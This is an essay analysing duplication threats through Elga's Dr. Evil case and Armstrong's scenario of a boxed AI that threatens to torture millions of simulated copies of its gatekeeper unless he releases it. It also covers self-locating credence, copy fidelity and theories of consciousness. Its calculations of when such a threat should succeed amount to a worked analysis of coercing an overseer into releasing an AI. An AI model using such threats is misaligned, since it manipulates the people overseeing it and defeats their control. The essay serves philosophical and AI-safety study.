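# Duplication threats: can a person be simulated well enough, and could anyone prove it?

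## What is a duplication threat, and what has to be true for it to work?

A duplication threat is a threat to harm copies of the person who receives it, made in the hope that this person will fear being one of the copies. The threatener, who may be a person or an AI, claims that copies of the target exist and that any copy who refuses some demand will suffer. A copy may be a physical duplicate or a computer simulation, and the original is the person who was copied. The idea comes from philosophy, where it is a puzzle about what people should believe about their own place in the world. It has since entered discussions of AI safety, where the worry is that a confined AI might use such a threat to get released.

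### Dr. Evil and the gatekeeper

The standard example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter saying that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. It says that Dup's experiences are at each moment indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and that both are now reading the letter. If Dup does within ten minutes what Dr. Evil would do to deactivate the battlestation and surrender, the Force will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him.

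The Force cannot touch Dr. Evil on the moon. It has power only over Dup. Elga nevertheless concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, because once he has read the letter he can no longer be sure that he is Dr. Evil. (Hence the missing name: a letter that began "Dear Dr. Evil" would have been false in one of its two copies, or would have given the game away.)

In Elga's set-up, Dr. Evil knows that the Force "never issues false or misleading messages". That assumption is reasonable for Elga's purpose, which is to work out what Dr. Evil should believe about who he is once he knows a duplicate exists. But someone who had made no duplicate could send the same letter, and a recipient without that guarantee would first have to ask whether Dup exists at all.

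In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described an AI making this threat. The AI is "in a box", meaning that it runs on a computer cut off from the world, and it can only exchange text with a gatekeeper named Dave, who has the power to let it out. After its other arguments fail, it tells Dave that unless he releases it, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years, meaning years as the copies experience them, however little time passes for Dave. Every copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and relive his experiences since then, and the AI will torture only the copies who decide not to release it. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

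Elga's duplicate needed a body and a fake moon base. Armstrong's copies are software, so there can be several million of them instead of one, though whether any hardware in the box could run that many is a separate question. Armstrong's story also differs from Elga's in that nobody vouches for the AI. He asks the reader to consider the case where Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, but only in a note after the story.

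### Credence about which one you are

Dr. Evil's uncertainty can survive complete knowledge of the facts. He may know that there is one man on the moon and one in a laboratory, what each is wearing and what will happen to each, and still not know which of them he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts the philosopher David Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. The entry borrows an image from the literature to describe this position, that of having the whole map but being unable to place the "you are here" arrow on it. A belief about where the arrow goes is a self-locating belief. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so a self-locating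 credence is a degree of belief about which individual one is, or what time it is.

Elga's rule for these credences, which he calls Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centered world is a complete way things might be, together with a marked individual and a marked time. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and experiences that feel the same. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, rejects the principle, while Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find it reasonable but think Elga's derivation of it is circular.

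The arithmetic is simple. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, state the rule as a fraction: the number of indistinguishable individuals for whom a hypothesis is true, divided by the number of such individuals altogether. Call a copy a matching copy if its state is subjectively indistinguishable from the original's at the moment of decision. If N matching copies exist alongside one original, there are N + 1 candidates and the hypothesis "I am the original" is true of one of them, so

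credence in being the original = 1/(N + 1).

Dr. Evil has one copy (N = 1), so his credence in being the original should be one half. *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) varies the story so that the philosophers build two replicas, and Dr. Evil's credence that he will see a terrestrial landscape when he opens the door rises to two thirds. With a million copies, the target's credence in being the original falls to 1/1,000,001, so he should be about 99.9999% confident that he is a copy.

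Dr. Evil can't use his memories to tell whether he is the original, because Dup also remembers growing up as a young mastermind. Nor can Dave conclude that no copy exists yet because the AI speaks of copies it *will* create. A copy that relives the last five minutes an hour from now will read the same words. Elga's principle applies to times as well as people. In his example, a man named O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory of the first waking. When he wakes, he should consider the two times equally likely. Dave is in much the same position if the AI does go on to make its copies.

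The fraction 1/(N + 1) is the right credence in being the original only for a target who already knows that N matching copies exist. It doesn't measure how likely the copies are to exist. Elga's principle divides credence among individuals who inhabit the same world. He expressly rejects the wider claim that any two indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence, which would require everyone to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. Reading a claim that a million copies exist therefore doesn't, by itself, lower the target's credence in being the original to one in a million.

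Even where the copies are certain to exist, Dr. Evil could have used the rule to protect himself in advance. He could have installed hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each to be tortured if it ever surrendered. With 300 brains installed, he would count 302 candidates on reading the letter (himself, Dup and the brains) and should be over 99% confident that he was one of the brains and would be tortured if he surrendered. The Force could have forestalled this with thousands of brains that would be tortured if they did not surrender, and Dr. Evil could have answered with millions. Elga, who invented the rule, admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on such a "brain race".

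### Pity and fear

Armstrong's AI could persuade Dave to open the box in either of two ways, which discussions of the scenario often confuse. First, Dave might pity the copies. Torturing a million people for a thousand years each adds up to a billion years of torture, and a decent man could open the box to prevent that even if he were certain that he himself was safe outside the simulation. This is ordinary hostage-taking with simulated hostages, and it would work as well with a million simulated strangers as with copies of Dave.

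Or Dave might be afraid that he is a copy. Elga's Dr. Evil is a useful example because he has no pity to appeal to. Before the letter arrives, he declares that he does not care what happens to any duplicates the Force may create. After reading it, he may still not care about them, but he has a reason to surrender because he is no longer certain that he is the original.

The difference lies in what the target believes. The Stanford entry describes the philosopher John Perry's example of two hikers who agree on all the relevant facts, including that a bear is attacking one of them. The one under attack curls into a ball, and the other runs for help. A target who thinks "I may be a copy" is like the hiker under attack, while one who thinks "the copies will suffer" is like the hiker who runs for help. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) makes the same point about Dr. Evil: if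 he believes the proposition he would express as "I am Dup", and does not want to be tortured, he will be motivated to surrender. The subject here is fear of being a copy, and pity for copies is relevant only where it affects that fear.

How severe the punishment must be to make the target give in depends partly on the number of copies. Elga distinguishes what Dr. Evil should believe from what he should do given his beliefs and values, and deals almost entirely with belief. Neither he nor Armstrong calculates when the target should give in, but the calculation is short. Suppose there are N copies and the target cares only about his own fate. Let h be the harm of the punishment and c the harm to the original of giving in, measured on the same scale, and assume that a copy who gives in loses nothing. If the target refuses, he suffers h with probability N/(N + 1). If he gives in, he suffers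 c with probability 1/(N + 1). Giving in therefore has the lower expected harm whenever N × h is greater than c. With one copy, the punishment must be worse than surrender, but with a million copies it only has to be more than a millionth as bad.

A conscientious gatekeeper is harder to persuade. He dreads the damage the AI would do to everyone else if released, and he may reason that since his copies think exactly as he does, the original will decide whatever he decides. He then counts c in full whether or not he is the original, and should give in only if h × N/(N + 1) exceeds c. Going from one copy to a million only about doubles the force of the threat, because the fraction rises from one half to almost one. If he thinks the AI's release would be worse than his own torture, no number of copies should persuade him, at least if fear of being tortured is his only reason to give in.

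### The conditions

Both calculations assume that the copies exist, that they match, and that refusal is punished. A duplication threat that works through fear depends on six conditions in all, which the two thought experiments meet in different ways.

| Condition | Elga's Dr. Evil | Armstrong's boxed AI |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener has the information about the target that copying requires | Assumed, with no account of how the Force got it | Implied by the AI's claim, with no source given |
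| The copy matches the original at the moment of decision | Part of the truthful letter | The AI claims it |
| The copy has experiences | Part of the truthful letter | The AI claims it |
| Enough copies run | One copy, in the truthful letter | The AI claims several million |
| The threatener would carry out the punishment | Part of the truthful letter | The AI claims it |
| The target has reason to believe all this | Assumed: Dr. Evil knows that the Force does not mislead | Left open, except in the variant with a trustworthy AI |

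Everything in Elga's column follows from one assumption, that Dr. Evil knows the letter is true. In Armstrong's column, every entry but the last is a claim the AI makes to Dave, its jailer, and it has an obvious motive to lie. Some of the claims look doubtful even within the story. Dave has spoken to the AI only twice, once for three seconds about the weather and once for twenty seconds, and Armstrong doesn't suggest where else it could have learned enough to rebuild his mind. The punishment is also doubtful, because if the AI hasn't yet run its copies when Dave refuses, it has to stay on long enough to run them, and Dave is standing next to it and could switch it off.

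On most readings, though not all, a duplication threat works only if the copies have experiences. If simulated people felt nothing, nobody in the simulation would suffer, and a target who noticed that he was feeling something could conclude that he was not simulated. Some philosophers would dispute that last inference.

The sixth condition, that the target believes the threat, can be met without the other five, or fail even when they are met. A gatekeeper who believes the AI without good reason will release a machine that has never run a copy of anyone. One who disbelieves it may refuse while a million copies of him, reasoning just as he does, also refuse and suffer for it. The facts about scanning, computing and punishment affect his decision only by giving him grounds for belief. A target who thinks any one of the first five conditions is unlikely to be met has less reason to suppose he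 is a copy.

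## How closely must a copy match before its target should doubt which one it is?

The Philosophy Defense Force made a perfect duplicate of Dr. Evil. A threatener with an incomplete record of its target would get some details wrong, and whether the threat would still work depends on what the copy must share with the original.

### What has to match

Elga's rule depends only on whether two predicaments in the same world feel the same from the inside, so differences between bodies don't matter. Elga repeats a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who notices, while dusting some brains in vats, that they all receive their sensations from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Although the brains have no hands or dusters, if the man is confident that some of them are in states he couldn't distinguish from his own, he ought to wonder whether he is one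 of them. If there are very many such brains, he ought to think it likely.

The rule also compares individuals at particular times, so it doesn't matter if their lives diverge later, as they must once the threatener punishes a copy.

A copy can match the original's decisions without matching his experience. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a predictor offers a player a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The predictor only has to be right about the choice. It could simulate the player's brain, or just rely on the fact that people who talk like him take one box. A stricter standard requires the copy to have the original's character, abilities and memories, and to go on living as he would have. This standard applies when someone wants to know whether a copy could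 take over his job or his marriage.

A person has reason to fear being a copy only if the copy's experience matches his own at the time of the decision. *Philosophy in the Newspapers* explains this with the example of a man who isn't feeling cold and so knows that he isn't one of the people who are. He could only be someone whose experiences he couldn't tell from his own. A program need not have such experiences to predict him well. If Dave has refused every demand ever made of him, an AI could predict his next refusal with one line of code, and Dave has no reason to worry that he is that line of code. A behavioural model, which imitates what he says and does without modelling his brain, might even predict every word he types without containing anyone who remembers his childhood.

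The threat doesn't require a copy that matches the whole person, however. A copy that would lose its mind within a week is good enough if nothing seems wrong to it before it decides. Elga's letter allows ten minutes, and a person recalls only a small part of what he remembers in that time. The threatener still can't safely leave gaps, since the target may spend those minutes testing his memory.

### Imperfect copies

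Elga and his critics write about copies that succeed. The calculations below extend his rule to copies that may fail, and do not come from any published source.

Suppose the threatener makes N copies, each with a chance q of matching the original, so that about qN of them match. If N is 1,000,000 and q is 0.001, about 1,000 copies match. The target's credence in being the original is then roughly 1/1,001, so he should be 99.9% confident that he is a copy. He should be only slightly more confident if all 1,000,000 copies matched.

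With 100 copies and the same q, the expected number of matches is 0.1, and the chance that no copy matches is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Averaging over the possible numbers of matches, the target should be about 95% confident that he is the original. If he cares only about himself, he should hold out unless the punishment is about 20 times as bad as surrender. With the million copies, a punishment about a thousandth as bad as surrender would be enough to make him surrender.

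Both results assume that the copies fail independently, as though the threatener examined the target afresh each time. It would more probably build one record and run it many times, and then a mistake in the record would turn up in every copy. In that case q = 0.001 means a 0.1% chance that all million copies match and a 99.9% chance that none does. The target should be about 99.9% confident that he is the original, and adding more copies would hardly change this. (Some philosophers would give extra weight to possibilities that contain more people in the target's position. On their view, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million matches makes him almost certainly a copy.)

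Counting only the copies that match may also overstate the target's chance of being the original, because a copy with a false memory has nothing to check it against. Suppose the AI doesn't know the colour of Dave's childhood front door, so it gives each of 100 otherwise perfect copies one of ten colours at random. Dave remembers a blue door, and so do about ten of the copies. If he takes it as settled that the original's door was blue, he counts eleven candidates and puts his chance of being the original at 1/11. But his only evidence about the original's door is his own memory, and a copy who remembers green is just as sure of green. If he instead treats all ten colours as equally likely for the original, then the original was no more likely than any one copy to remember blue. His chance of being the original falls to 1/101, as if all the copies had matched.

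Elga avoids this difficulty by assuming, in a footnote, that Dr. Evil believes people can duplicate memories but can't fabricate them from scratch. He can therefore trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that those things happened to him. A target who suspects that the threatener has filled the gaps with guesses can't trust his memories even as a record of the original's life.

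Looser standards than Elga's are common in discussions of whether everyone might be living in a simulation. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) compares himself with all the people living on "minor variants of 21st century Earth", and says that details such as his name and address don't seem relevant to whether he is simulated. If Dave reasoned this way, the AI wouldn't have to copy him. It could invent a million gatekeepers with different names and show each of them the same threat, and knowing his own name wouldn't reassure Dave that he wasn't one of them.

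Mistakes help the target only if a copy would notice them, such as a missing year, a mother whose face he can't picture, or small print that changes when he looks at it twice. If the AI's copies tend to have faults like these, and Dave looks for them and finds none, he has some reason to think he is the original. The q in the calculation should therefore be closer to the chance that a copy has no fault it can detect, which may be a good deal higher than the chance that the copy is accurate.

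Copies that nearly match also cause trouble for Elga's definition. Weatherson imagines that Dr. Evil has duplicated a student named Dakota 999 times and put the thousand Dakotas in a thousand coloured cells. The colours run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, in steps too small to see. Each Dakota is indistinguishable from the next one along, so by Elga's rule she should give equal credence to being either of them. Repeating this step around the cells implies that a Dakota looking at green walls should think it just as likely that she is in the red cell, which is absurd. Weatherson suggests two repairs. Elga could deny that any two different colours are really indistinguishable, or he could count two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same predicaments. Under either repair, Dakotas in neighbouring cells no longer match. Yet a Dakota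 in a green cell still can't say which green cell she is in, so a copy can leave its target in doubt without meeting the definition.

### Does the original have better evidence?

All of this assumes that a person's evidence consists of what he seems to remember and how things feel to him. Weatherson objects that many philosophers reject this assumption. On Timothy Williamson's theory, for instance, a person's evidence is what he knows. If Dr. Evil knows by looking that he is on the moon, that fact is part of his evidence and rules out his being Dup. Dup, who is in a laboratory, lacks that evidence. The two men therefore need not have the same credences, even though they feel exactly alike.

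Externalists about evidence hold that a person's evidence depends partly on his surroundings, while internalists hold that it depends only on what is going on in his mind. Externalists differ over what sets the original apart. John Campbell holds that two prisoners in duplicate cells, looking at duplicate coffee cups, have different experiences because they are looking at different cups. If he is right, Elga's rule may be true, but it doesn't apply to Dr. Evil and Dup. Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), also mentions W. V. Quine's view that evidence consists of the stimulation of the sense organs. A simulated person has no eyes to stimulate, so on that view the original could rule out being software, but not being Dup, who has eyes.

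Weatherson concedes that the objection isn't devastating, since Elga presumably rejects these theories and merely citing them would beg the question. The best internalist reply is that news of a duplicate undermines evidence that would normally be good enough. Elga supports it with a case in which researchers copy a man named Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. If whoever wakes trusts his memories of being Al, he will conclude that the coin landed heads. Al can see the night before that the waker will reach this conclusion however the coin lands, and that it has a 90% chance of being wrong.

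An externalist can answer that if Al is the one who wakes, he has better evidence than the duplicate would have had, so his confidence is justified. But he can't check whether he has that evidence. Weatherson notes, following Williamson, that a simulated person may not know that her evidence differs from that of someone who sees the real thing. A target who asks whether he has the original's evidence or a copy's is again asking which of them he is. He can also be frightened without being sure that externalism is false. Suppose he thinks it 90% likely that externalism is true and that he is the original, and would otherwise be nearly certain that he is one of a million copies. He then faces about a one-in-ten chance of torture if he refuses.

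Nick Bostrom, who proposed the argument that we may be living in a simulation, has a different reply. He discussed externalism in answer to Weatherson in *The simulation argument* (2005), and again in a letter published on a blog as *Bostrom's response to my discussion of …* (2011). If we knew that everyone with our observations was simulated, he writes, we could deduce that we were simulated too. As the simulated fraction rises through 90%, 99% and 99.9%, our credence that we are simulated should plausibly rise towards certainty. The argument is appealing, but an externalist can resist it. As long as one person is really looking at the moon, that person has evidence that nobody has once the fraction reaches 100%, so the externalist will expect credence to jump at the end.

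The blog post *Indifference* objects that Elga's rule makes scepticism too easy, because anyone with enough skill and money could win any argument by building brains in vats that match their opponent's brain. It proposes that a person's prior beliefs should also count. Dr. Evil was sure that he was on the moon, so under this proposal he should be unimpressed by the letter. But Dup has inherited the same prior belief and would be unimpressed for the same reason.

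Weatherson's own objection to Elga's number, which doesn't depend on externalism, is that Elga treats an uncertain matter as a risky one. A matter is risky when there is good reason to assign it a particular probability, as at a roulette table, and uncertain when there isn't, as with whether a nuclear attack will happen this century. A target who knows of one duplicate might treat being the original and being the duplicate alike by giving both the same range of credences, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1. He would still be in doubt about who he is, but he could no longer use 1/(N + 1) to work out whether to give in.

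### How long a match lasts

Two identical brains in identical rooms wouldn't stay identical for long. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, but the junctions between neurons, called synapses, pass them on unreliably. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that a single synapse between certain cells in the cortex of a living animal responds to a spike only about one time in ten. In the detailed model of a single neuron in *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision*, this randomness alone blurred the neuron's spike times by 1 to 7 milliseconds.

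In what amounts to a small copying experiment, Nolte and colleagues also simulated a patch of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons, saved its complete state, and restarted it twice from that state with different random noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages of corresponding neurons in the two runs differed by more than half as much as they would in two unrelated runs. The two runs remained slightly more alike than unrelated runs for about 400 milliseconds. When the researchers removed the randomness and instead gave one neuron an extra spike, the runs still diverged, though more slowly.

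Living brains are sensitive in the same way. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, found that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex produced about 28 more in the cells it connects to. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, report that when they used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in awake mice, about 15% of the other neurons they were recording fired more within 132 milliseconds. Earlier studies had estimated that a spike in a mouse's cortex influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons.

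Armstrong's AI proposes to start each copy five minutes before the present, which is 750 times as long as the trace lasted in the simulated cortex. If matching meant having the same spikes, no copy could still match by the time of the decision, and neither could Dup. But experience probably doesn't depend on every spike. London and colleagues infer from this noise that the cortex carries information mainly in how often neurons fire, and much less in exactly when. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network that represents a stimulus stably even though its spikes vary greatly. And when Nolte and colleagues fed the same sensory input to both runs, the overall pattern of activity looked almost identical, although the individual voltages drifted apart as fast as before. So two Daves reading the same sentence may well have much the same experience.

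Small differences in brain activity can sometimes change behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites experiments in which rodents detected the stimulation of a single cortical cell, though the cell had to fire a rapid burst of spikes. Nobody has measured how long two identical human brains would keep thinking the same thoughts, because no such pair has been available to study, but their thoughts would probably diverge within five minutes.

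They then no longer match by Elga's definition, but neither knows which of these thoughts the original is having. If the noise is of the same kind in both brains, thinking about lunch is no evidence of being one Dave or the other. Weatherson makes the related objection to Elga that Al will have stray thoughts on waking and doesn't know that they are unrelated to whether he is Al. That is a reason for Al to be less sure of his exact credence, but not a reason to raise it rather than lower it. A copy can therefore diverge from the original for the whole ten minutes without weakening the threat, as long as nothing it thinks or sees reveals that it is a copy.

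The drift matters more for what the copies decide. A conscientious gatekeeper could largely ignore their number by reasoning that the original would choose whatever he chose. If Dave has settled reasons for refusing, a few stray spikes are unlikely to change his mind, and his copies will refuse too. If he is torn, the noise may lead some copies to choose differently from others. The more his choice depends on noise, the less he can count on the original to choose as he does, and the more the number of copies counts against him again.

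## Would a simulated person have experiences, and does the threat need that?

Suppose Dave, the gatekeeper in Armstrong's story, accepts that the AI is running a million detailed simulations of his brain. He might still refuse to open the box, reasoning that he can feel the chair under him and a program can't feel anything, so he isn't a program. Dave appeals only to what he feels, whereas externalists about evidence had to appeal to facts about the original's surroundings, which the original can't check. If the copies feel nothing, they have no experiences that match his, and Elga's rule gives him no reason to wonder whether he is one of them.

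### "I am conscious, so I am not the copy"

An unconscious copy of Dave would type the same argument. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) calls two systems functional isomorphs if their parts are in corresponding states and interact in the same pattern, whatever the parts are made of. Functional isomorphs behave alike, so a copy that is a functional isomorph of Dave will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any. If Dave and a million such copies all typed "I can feel the chair", someone reading the transcripts couldn't use those words to pick out the original.

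The argument may still be a good one for Dave. In Elga's story, Al's duplicate might wake in his place, and Al can't trust his memories because he can foresee that they would probably mislead whoever woke. If Dave's copies are unconscious, a million of them will type a false conclusion, but nobody will be misled, since, as Chalmers remarks of such systems, there is in a sense nobody in there to be wrong. In that case Dave is the only conscious being who uses the argument, and his conclusion is correct.

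A sceptic could object that the processes in Dave's brain would have made him judge that he was conscious even if he weren't. Dave has to answer that his evidence is the feeling itself, not his judgement about it. Some functionalists won't accept that answer, because they think a feeling is nothing more than its role in producing judgements and behaviour. But they also think a good enough copy has feelings, so they would reject Dave's argument anyway.

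The argument's weak point is the premise that the copies feel nothing. Dave can tell from his experience that he is conscious, but not what he is made of. If simulated people are conscious, then a simulated Dave also feels a chair under him and wrongly concludes by the same argument that he isn't simulated. Dave needs some other reason to think that software can't feel.

### Functionalism, integrated information and life

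Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes a version of this view, which he calls substrate-independence. He assumes that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. He doesn't assume that behaving like a human would be enough, so a behavioural model of Dave might feel nothing even if Bostrom is right.

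Chalmers argues for functionalism with a story about a man at a basketball game whose neurons are gradually replaced by silicon chips, each of which does exactly what its neuron did. If the all-silicon brain at the end has no experiences, the man's experiences must have either vanished suddenly when one neuron was replaced or faded along the way. Sudden vanishing would require a law of nature unlike any we know. If they faded, then partway through the replacement the man, whom Chalmers calls Joe, exclaims at the bright red uniforms while seeing a tepid pink, and complains of a throbbing headache while feeling only the mildest twinge. Joe would be rational yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain is conscious too, though he presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

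If copies like Joe are possible, Dave's argument could mislead someone. Joe would insist that his experiences were too vivid to be a copy's. He would also have less to fear from the AI, since he might feel very little under torture even if he screamed.

Chalmers also imagines a switch that flips a person between a neural circuit and its silicon equivalent, and argues that the person would have to notice if their experience changed with each flip. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) replies that the person might well miss a real difference when introspecting. In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, Mogensen challenges the argument based on Joe's case, partly by appealing to vagueness about consciousness.

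Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that if consciousness depends on causal organisation, a computer that physically has the same organisation as a brain has the same experiences, even if people call it a simulation. To the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet, they reply that this shows only that a simulation isn't made of the same stuff as the original. For the organisation to be the same, each internal state must be a real part of the machine's workings, and interfering with it must have the effects that interfering with the corresponding brain state would have. A film of a brain fails this test, as does a table that lists the right output for every input. They leave open whether an ordinary digital computer could pass, and they don't claim to have shown that consciousness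 depends on causal organisation.

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think an ordinary computer can't be conscious in the way a brain is, whatever program it runs. In 2015 the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch set out the theory's measure in *Consciousness*. It is based on how the state of each part of a physical system constrains the past and future states of the others. The system's integrated information is how much this pattern of causes and effects changes when the system is cut where the cut makes the least difference, and it is supposed to measure how conscious the system is. A brain scores highly, but according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer's hardware would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure, so running even a very detailed simulation of a brain wouldn't make it conscious.

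Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through small cases in which a basic computer simulates another system made of simple on-off units. The two do exactly the same thing but, by IIT's measure, don't have the same experience. This result follows from IIT's postulates, so someone who rejects them has no reason to accept it. Kanai and Ma question the theory's assumptions that the parts to be analysed are the hardware components and that a system can be conscious at only one level of description.

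Biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on biology. John Searle, who named the view, tells the silicon brain story differently from Chalmers. In his version, quoted in Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006), the patient finds that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object in front of him. More recently, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

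In a later essay, Seth calls consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation". Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, praises the essay as a rigorous challenge to computational accounts. One of Seth's reasons, according to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. A functionalist could agree and add metabolism to the simulation. Seth must therefore also claim that simulated metabolism isn't enough for consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

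These disagreements matter much more for Armstrong's story than for Elga's. Dup is made of flesh, so he is conscious on all three views. A simulated Dave on conventional servers has experiences if functionalism is true and the simulation is detailed enough, but not if IIT or Seth is right. A simulation on chips physically wired like a brain could satisfy IIT as well. It's hard to see how an experiment could settle the matter, because the obvious test is to ask the copy, and an unconscious copy would give the same answers as a conscious one.

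### Fear under uncertainty

Dave may therefore be unsure whether copies like his would be conscious. Let r be his credence that they would. The following calculation applies Elga's rule to this case and doesn't come from a published source. Suppose Dave knows that there are N copies and that they match him if they are conscious at all. If they are conscious, his chance of being a copy is N/(N + 1), and if they aren't, it is zero. Overall it is

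credence in being a copy = r × N/(N + 1).

With r = 0.1 and one copy, this comes to 5% instead of 50%. With a million copies it is just under 10% instead of almost 100%, and adding more can't raise it above 10%. If he cares only about himself, a million copies should make him give in only if the punishment is at least about nine times as bad as surrender, rather than a millionth as bad.

The result for large N changes if Dave gives more weight to possibilities that contain more observers. His credence in being a copy is then rN/(rN + 1), which is about 9% with one copy and 99.999% with a million copies.

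He could also reach that figure by modifying his own argument. Suppose he first assumes that he is equally likely to be any of the million and one systems, conscious or not, and then notices that he is conscious. If the copies feel nothing, his chance of being conscious was only one in a million and one. If they do feel, he was certain to be conscious. His own consciousness is therefore strong evidence that the copies are conscious, a conclusion he wanted to avoid. He can escape it by denying that he could ever have been an unconscious program, since his being conscious would then not be a matter of luck. Elga's rule supports this reply because it applies only to individuals whose experiences feel the same.

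### When the copy needn't feel anything

A simulation of Dave might matter to him even if he could never have been the simulation. Suppose the AI runs a model of Dave to predict whether he will open the box, and what it does to him depends on the result. The predictor in Newcomb's problem could work this way. If the model follows the same steps as Dave, it will have produced the same answer he does. Supporters of functional decision theory think he should choose as though he were settling the output of every system that runs his decision procedure, including the model. This reasoning applies even if Dave is right that he is conscious and the model isn't. Causal decision theorists reject it because the model has already run and nothing Dave does now can change its output.

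On this reading, the AI can't threaten to torture the model, because an unconscious model can't suffer. It has to threaten Dave himself or something he cares about. It might claim, for instance, that it wrote software for a hospital and hid a fault in it only if its model of Dave refused. The AI would then need some power outside the box, whereas the Philosophy Defense Force needed no power over Dr. Evil on the moon. Running the model a million times wouldn't make the threat stronger, because one accurate prediction is enough.

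Dave may also benefit from being predictable in this way. If the AI runs its model of him to test the threat, and the model predicts that he would refuse, the AI has less reason to threaten him.

### Does running a program twice make two experiences?

If the copies are conscious, it is still unclear how many experiences they have between them. A deterministic program run twice on the same input goes through the same states both times. Bostrom uses "Duplication" for the view that two brains or computers in identical states have two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they have only one.

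Unification would make some duplication threats much weaker. A million identical runs would produce one experience, and the original, whose noisy brain had diverged from the simulation, would have another. If Dave divided his credence equally between the two, he would be 50% confident that he was the original, however many times the AI ran the program.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. In an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably already occurs somewhere, nobody could ever cause any pain. These are good reasons to hope that Unification is false, but they don't show that it is.

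His argument from evidence is more persuasive. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some observers will have the experience of reading 3.1 instead, because of faulty instruments or delusions. A reading of 2.7 is normally evidence for that figure because such experiences would be rare if it were correct. If identical experiences counted only once, the wrong readings would be as common as the right ones, and Unification's supporters would need another explanation of how we learn anything from observation.

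Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs, while someone swaps their matter piece by piece until each brain's matter has moved to the other end. If you were one of these brains, there would be no moment at which you crossed the table, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there could just as well be two separate streams of experience throughout. Kanai and Ma also count two physical systems with the same organisation as two instances.

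Zuboff goes much further and holds that there is only one person in all conscious life. If that were true, Dr. Evil would be the one tortured whichever body the Force tortured, so his indifference to his duplicates would be a mistake.

A threatener worried about Unification could give each copy slightly different random noise, so that the copies' thoughts diverged and their experiences were no longer identical.

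Even if Duplication is true, more hardware doesn't always mean more experiences. Bostrom imagines slicing a computer's wires and components lengthwise and insulating the halves from each other. The result is two computers running the same program, and so two experiences. Each half could now respond to different inputs. If an engineer instead doubles each component but joins the outputs again before the next one, the halves never work independently and there is still one experience. Bostrom also argues that a computer with unreliable parts that happened to run the program correctly might produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85. It would feel the same as a whole one, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache.

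Bostrom uses this idea against Chalmers's story about Joe. The quantity of Joe's experience might fade while the red he sees stays as bright as ever. Joe would then have nothing to notice, and he would not be wrong about how things looked to him.

The AI couldn't save work by simulating Dave once and playing back a recording a million times. By Kanai and Ma's standard, a recording has no experiences, because its states don't respond to interference as a brain's would, so playing it back wouldn't increase N.

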